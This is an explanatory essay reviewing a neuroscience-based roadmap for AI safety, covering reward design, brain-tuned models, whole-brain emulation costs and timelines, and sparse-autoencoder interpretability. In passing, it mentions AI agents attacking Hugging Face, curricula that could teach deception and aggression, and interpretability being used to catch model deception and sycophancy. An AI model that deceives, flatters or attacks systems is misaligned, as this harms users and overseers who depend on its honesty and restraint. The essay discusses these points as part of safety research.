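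Byrnes has since moved from neuroscience towards engineering. *Reward Function Design*, a 2025 post, argues that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents, though Byrnes doesn't claim to know the general principle behind them. *My AGI safety research 2025 review 26 plans* reports huge progress on how compassion and norm-following might work in the brain, but says that applying it to AI felt like "wading through mud, waist deep". So even a good theory of human drives may leave most of the engineering problem unsolved.

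His programme also depends on what kind of AI people build. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he expects AI research to return to agents that learn mainly from rewards, as the game-playing systems of the 2010s did. Today's leading systems learn first from human text and later from rewards. If that continues, a reward function copied from the hypothalamus would act on a system that had already learned many human attitudes, good and bad, from that text.

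### Training AI on brain activity

As a second approach, Mineault and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on brain recordings, which doesn't require anyone to write down the brain's goals. Most AI training uses what people produce, such as their text or choices, and a model can learn to reproduce these without learning the reasons behind them. The recordings are meant to teach it something about the process behind a decision as well. This might help most where people can't easily explain themselves, as with moral judgements or intuitions about whom to trust. The models might also pick up things people hide, such as malice.

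The best results so far are in speech. In 2024, Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes how the researchers add a layer that converts the model's output into a predicted scan, then adjust this layer and most of the model to reduce the prediction error. They train a separate model for each listener. According to Mineault and colleagues, the tuned models relied less on low-level features of sound and became better at tasks that need some grasp of meaning, including speech recognition.

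The one test on moral judgement found no benefit. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four small language models on brain scans of people judging how moral various actions were, on a standard set of ethics questions, or on both. Adding the scans didn't consistently improve the models' answers. It didn't make them significantly better at predicting brain activity either. The largest model's score was 0.271 before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both. Mineault and colleagues suspect there was too little data. That is plausible, and the models were also tiny by current standards, but there is still no evidence that the method works for moral judgement.

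Most later studies test whether tuning helps models predict brain activity. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on brain scans also improves predictions of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, so the models aren't just learning the scanner's quirks. *RABBiT* (2026) uses tuning to predict a new listener's brain responses to speech with few or no examples from that listener. In vision, Gokce and colleagues found small but consistent gains that carried over between types of recording, though accuracy on the original task fell slightly.

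*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) is more relevant to safety. It reports that among models that handle both images and text, those more similar to the early visual cortex tend to be more resistant to sycophantic manipulation. The result is intriguing, but the early visual cortex is far removed from the brain areas that deal with morality or trust.

Brain data also have to be worth their cost. Mineault and colleagues see two cases in which they could be: when behaviour can't reveal the information at all, or when recordings provide more information per dollar. For the second case they use a benchmark of about 10 bits per second, one estimate of how much information people's actions convey. These are some of the rates they collected from research on brain-computer interfaces:

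| Recording method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movement | 0.087 |

Some EEG systems score higher by having people look at flickering symbols, but a model can learn little from this about how those people think. Implanted electrodes pass the benchmark but require surgery. fMRI comes within a factor of two of it, but scanners are expensive to run, and useful fine-tuning would probably take tens or hundreds of hours per person.

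Making brain data cheaper than behavioural data looks very hard. A healthy person can say the words that an implant decodes, and companies can collect speech and text from millions of people. Behavioural experiments can also reveal a lot about how people think. In some studies, researchers asked people which two of three pictures were most alike, and used the answers to make vision models more human-like and more robust. The stronger case for brain data is that it could reveal things behaviour doesn't, such as whether someone is sincere. For that purpose, the amount of information matters less than whether the recordings contain the right information, and the moral-judgement study is the only attempt so far that comes close.

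### Retracing evolution

Zador's evolutionary curriculum would copy the process that produced the brain's goals. Agents would start with movement and simple senses, then face predators and competitors, learn to cooperate, and finally use tools. Engineers would train each generation with gradient-based methods instead of waiting for random mutations. They would also compress what each generation learned before passing it on, much as a genome of about one gigabyte encodes a far more complex brain. Zador expects the compression to keep general solutions and discard odd ones.

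The strongest argument for taking AI's goals from the brain is that animals have always had to balance competing goals. A thirsty zebra has to decide whether a drink is worth the risk of meeting a crocodile. AI engineers usually combine goals in one formula with fixed weights, and one goal often dominates. Zador hopes that agents that learned early to balance basic needs would share enough with humans to be "domesticated", as dogs were.

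He uses a simple search problem to show why stages would help. Suppose finding a good solution takes 20 left-or-right choices, and the searcher learns whether they were correct only at the end. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible paths. Four known waypoints along the correct path would divide it into five stretches of four choices. Each stretch has 2^4 = 16 possible paths, so the whole search takes at most 5 × 16 = 80 attempts.

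Waypoints speed up the search only if they are the right ones. If one is on the wrong branch, the search will never reach the target, however quick each stretch is. Evolutionary history gives a rough order in which abilities appeared, but it doesn't specify the training tasks or show how to tell when an agent has learned the right version of an ability. This is a particular problem for social goals. Evolution produced deception and aggression as well as cooperation, and a curriculum that includes predators and competitors could teach those too. Dogs already shared social instincts with humans before people spent many generations breeding the dogs they liked. An AI would have to acquire those instincts from the curriculum before anyone could domesticate it.

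## Brain simulation, interpretability and the time each needs

Simulating a whole human brain would avoid having to choose which goals to copy, because the simulation would have all of them, but it is the slowest of the eight proposals. The quickest is to study AI systems with methods from neuroscience, which AI researchers already do.

### Why a simulated brain might be safer

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to think that simulating human brains is a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives. People would understand a simulated human because they have long experience of human minds, and the simulation would understand them. It would also inherit human motives and values. Finally, building one would take so much scanning equipment that everyone could anticipate it and prepare.

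Mineault and colleagues find a flaw in each reason. People might not understand a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Crude simulations might help engineers build better ones, so progress could still be sudden. But the researchers add that a simulation only has to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. They cite a workshop that ranked emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience approach to AI safety but the least feasible.

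Newer estimates weaken two of these doubts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 essay written with help from the AI model Claude, estimates that emulating one person would take roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and run at no more than about five times human speed. Scanning a brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, which would be hard to hide.

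Reproducing a person's values is harder. Most brain simulations fix the strength of every connection, so they can't learn. To act like a particular person for more than a few minutes, an emulation would also need the rules for how connections change, which researchers understand poorly. The essay compares an emulation with slightly wrong rules to someone on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same person but learns and feels differently. Human values are the most important safety reason to emulate a brain, and they depend on the part that is hardest to get right. The essay also argues that researchers can already see inside language models far better than they could inside an emulated brain.

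### Two ways to simulate a brain

The roadmap covers two kinds of simulation. One is an embodied digital twin. Researchers use recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour to train a network to predict the next moment of activity from the moments before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. They then connect the network to a simulated body in a simulated world, so that its actions affect what it senses next, and train it further on situations that are rare in the recordings. Aldarondo and colleagues have done part of this with a virtual rat. They trained a network to move a simulated body the way real rats moved, and activity inside the network came to resemble activity in the rats' movement circuits.

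A biophysically detailed model starts from the connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Researchers add the electrical properties of each neuron and calculate how signals spread. A 2024 model of the fruit fly brain uses a simple rule for its roughly 140,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, the total slowly decays, and the neuron fires if the total crosses a threshold. When the researchers simulated sugar on the taste neurons, the model produced activity much like that of a real fly when it feeds. But Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain for the test, and that the model couldn't fly, learn or socialise.

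The two kinds of model can fail in different ways. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the processes that produced the diary. An embodied twin learns from much more data than a diary contains, but like a sensory twin, it could match the recordings without working the way the brain does.

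It is also hard to say when a simulation has succeeded. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a strict standard: given the state of the brain and body at one moment, x(T₀), the simulation should predict the state x(t) at every later time to within a fixed error ε. Mineault and colleagues think even a very good simulation could fail this, because small errors grow quickly in a system close to chaos. They compare this to forecasting, where we can predict the climate decades ahead but not the weather. Under the "embodied Turing test", a virtual beaver needn't do exactly what the real one did on a given day, as long as an observer who watches both can't tell which is real. The test suits beavers, but the behaviour that matters most for safety may be rare, and an observer could easily miss it. Mineault and colleagues want the test to cover unfamiliar environments, which would help.

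Engineers would build embodied twins much as they build language models. Mineault and colleagues say the safety case for the twins assumes that training on brain activity and giving the model a body would rule out enough unsafe kinds of intelligence to make a difference. They say this assumption is difficult to evaluate, and nobody has shown that it holds. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are also divided about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

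### What a connectome costs

To map a connectome with electron microscopes, researchers slice a brain into sheets less than 100 nanometres thick, photograph them and align the images. Software then traces each neuron from sheet to sheet, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading took about 33 person-years for the adult fruit fly. For a mouse, Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate of 300,000 to one million person-years, which would take up more than 97% of the project's budget. They scaled this estimate up by brain volume to get a cost for humans.

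Optical methods might avoid most of the proofreading. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it enough for ordinary light microscopes to show the connections. They also give each neuron its own combination of marker molecules, a "barcode", so that software can match fragments of the same cell. E11 Bio (2024), where the roadmap's co-author Andrew Payne works, is developing such a barcoding system, so he has a stake in the more hopeful estimates.

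| Brain | Method | Estimated cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse | Electron microscopy, proofreading only | $7–21 billion | Wellcome Trust, 2023 |
| Mouse | Swollen tissue, barcodes, AI tracing | $100 million over five years | Schons |
| Mouse | Optical, if barcodes remove the need for proofreading | $7 million, after $10 million for equipment | Mineault and colleagues |
| Human | Electron microscopy | $20–59 trillion | Mineault and colleagues |
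| Human | Optical, if everything works | Under $1 billion, in under ten years | Mineault and colleagues |

The last estimate looks very optimistic. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a billion dollars is little more than one cent per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost at roughly $100 per neuron in larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. At that price a mouse connectome would cost about $70 million, but a human one would still cost $86 billion. Barcodes could beat the trend, but a billion-dollar human connectome would require beating it by a factor of almost 100.

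Connectome technology is receiving funding, though on a smaller scale. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) features Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fly connectome. He now wants to use the method across biology.

A connectome alone wouldn't be enough to simulate a brain, because it shows which neurons connect but usually not how strongly, how the connections change with learning, or how hormones and other chemicals alter them. Researchers need recordings of living brains for much of this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Two of these five researchers also worked on the roadmap, and both groups conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of data.

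Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2025 scientists at the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, detailed enough to track voltages within the branches of single neurons. The roadmap had proposed a simpler version as a goal for the next seven years. But nobody has a mouse connectome, so the simulation can't yet follow the complete wiring of a real cortex. An earlier simulation with as many neurons as a human brain also lacked a connectome, so its builders inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one builder's brain. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed.

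Mineault and colleagues also propose simulating how people think without simulating their neurons. They would train cognitive architectures, which are formal models of how a mind represents, updates and uses knowledge, on people's behaviour in many tasks. Engineers could inspect each part of such a model separately. They wanted to use tasks on which people far outperform AI, such as the ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. That advantage ended in December 2024, a month after the roadmap first appeared, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original puzzles using a great deal of computing power. People still learn from less data in many settings, but a programme that depends on tasks AI can't do will have to keep finding new ones.

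### Interpretability

Some of the best-known interpretability work uses methods from the study of vision. In one study, researchers searched an image classifier for units that respond to curves. For each unit, they found the photos that excited it most and generated images by adjusting pixels step by step to increase its response. They then tested the promising units with curves of different orientations and degrees of bend, and plotted the responses. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. The units formed a family that preferred similar curves at different orientations. To check that they understood the mechanism, the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the circuit reproduced the main results.

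This works less well in language models, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of units have a single clear meaning. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier, and many moved from studying single neurons to studying patterns across populations.

Sparse autoencoders look for such patterns in AI. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder takes the activity of one layer of a model, x, and rewrites it as a longer list of features, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features:

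f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The squared difference penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalises many features being active at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature, and often find a clearer meaning than they would for a single unit.

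Sparse autoencoders are trained with almost the same loss that neuroscientists used in sparse coding, a 1990s theory in which the visual cortex represents each image with a few active neurons out of many. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best set of features for every image, while a sparse autoencoder learns to compute them in one step.

Researchers can also use the features to change how a model behaves. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge in conversations. Developers might use the same technique to reduce sycophancy or to check a model for deception that ordinary tests miss. Interpretability therefore bears more directly on safety than any of the simulation proposals, and it applies to the systems companies are building now.

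But it is less clear that AI researchers need more help from neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues write that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of its insights. Neuroscientists designed many of their tools for noisy recordings of a small share of neurons, whereas AI researchers can read every weight and activation exactly. Other tools analyse how activity in a recurrent network changes over time, and transformers, the design behind most language models, aren't recurrent in that way. The roadmap suggests trying methods from connectomics and dynamical systems anyway, but it gives no example of these methods revealing a safety problem that AI researchers had missed.

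The authors think neuroscientists have more to gain from borrowing AI researchers' methods than the reverse. AI researchers can delete part of a network, or copy the activity produced by one input into the network's processing of another, and see at once what changes. Neuroscientists can't easily do this to a brain, but they can do it to a digital twin of one. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) used this kind of analysis to find that the mouse twin is only a partial one. Such work helps neuroscience first, and will help AI safety only if the twins later prove useful for it.

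### Can neuroscience arrive in time?

Mineault and colleagues collected 151 papers to measure how fast the number of neurons that researchers can record at once is growing. They compared this with an estimate of the growth in AI computing power. Over seven years, the horizon they chose for large projects, their doubling times work out as follows:

| | Doubling time | Doublings in seven years | Growth in seven years |
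| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 4.4 | 21-fold |
| AI computing power | 6–10 months | 8.4–14 | 340- to 16,000-fold |

The AI figure still looks about right. The 2026 essay on emulation uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. At that rate the stock would double every nine or ten months, near the slow end of the range.

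The last column makes the gap look worse than it is, because models of the brain tend to improve by a similar amount with each doubling of the data. Measured in doublings, AI computing power is growing roughly two to three times as fast as imaging and six to ten times as fast as electrode recording. Neuroscience also doesn't have to keep pace with AI, because a project needs only enough data for its purpose. A few hours of recording may be enough for some sensory digital twins. The growth rates are a much bigger problem for whole-brain simulation. The authors expect imaging to reach ten million neurons in 2035, but a mouse has about 70 million.

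Mineault and his co-authors reply that more money and a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. This would give 11-fold growth over seven years instead of 2.5-fold, but only if the faster rate began immediately. They also argue that better tools and data would speed up neuroscience and its medical uses even if the benefit for AI safety were small. That is a good argument for funding neuroscience, but it doesn't help a safety funder, who has to compare these projects with other safety work.

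They recommend five projects for a coordinated effort over the next seven years, at a national laboratory, a non-profit or an ambitious start-up:

- Build better devices for recording from many neurons over long periods, including implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound.
- Record brain activity on a large scale while animals and people behave naturally.
- Create detailed virtual animals that could pass the embodied Turing test, and later use their world for an evolutionary curriculum.
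- Reconstruct the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons.
- Train large models that predict brain activity across many species and types of recording.

Mineault and his coauthors would leave three other lines of work to ordinary academic research: using brain data to make AI more robust, building better interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks for whether AI represents the world as people do. These are cheaper, and researchers can test them on existing AI systems. The projects that need the most money and coordination are mostly the ones that would take longest to benefit safety.

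A seven-year project that began when the roadmap came out would end in late 2031, but OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face by July 2026. Schons expects a human brain to be emulated in the next few decades rather than the next few years. He started out hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but he is now "less certain" because AI is developing so fast.

The 2026 essay argues that human-level AI will almost certainly arrive before brain emulation, and that such AI could then do most of the intellectual work of emulation far faster than people can now. Even then, the scanning, chemistry and tests on mice would take around a year or more. The essay estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. This is little more than a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Early spending on emulation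 would matter for safety mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development long enough to complete it.

In his August 2026 review of the 2014 forecasts, Mineault finds that the Allen Institute, which set out to catalogue the brain's cells and connections, delivered the datasets it had promised. The Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European effort to simulate the brain, did much worse. Its founder, Henry Markram, lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building software infrastructure. Mineault blames poor governance, overpromising, and the decision to simulate details that nobody could yet measure and that the project never planned to measure. The contrast supports the roadmap's emphasis on tools and data but is a warning about its simulation projects.

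Mineault also concludes that a detailed roadmap with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally achieve its goals, "especially on decades-long timelines". The AI safety roadmap is detailed, but it has no single organisation or budget behind it, and it may not have decades. In the same post, he describes the mood at a large neuroscience meeting as "febrile", with unstable funding and AI advancing rapidly into science.

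The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta. Its caption suggests a similar order of events, in which AI may help neuroscience in the short term and neuroscience may still provide insights for AI in the long term. That prospect is encouraging for a scientist, but AI safety may need those insights sooner.
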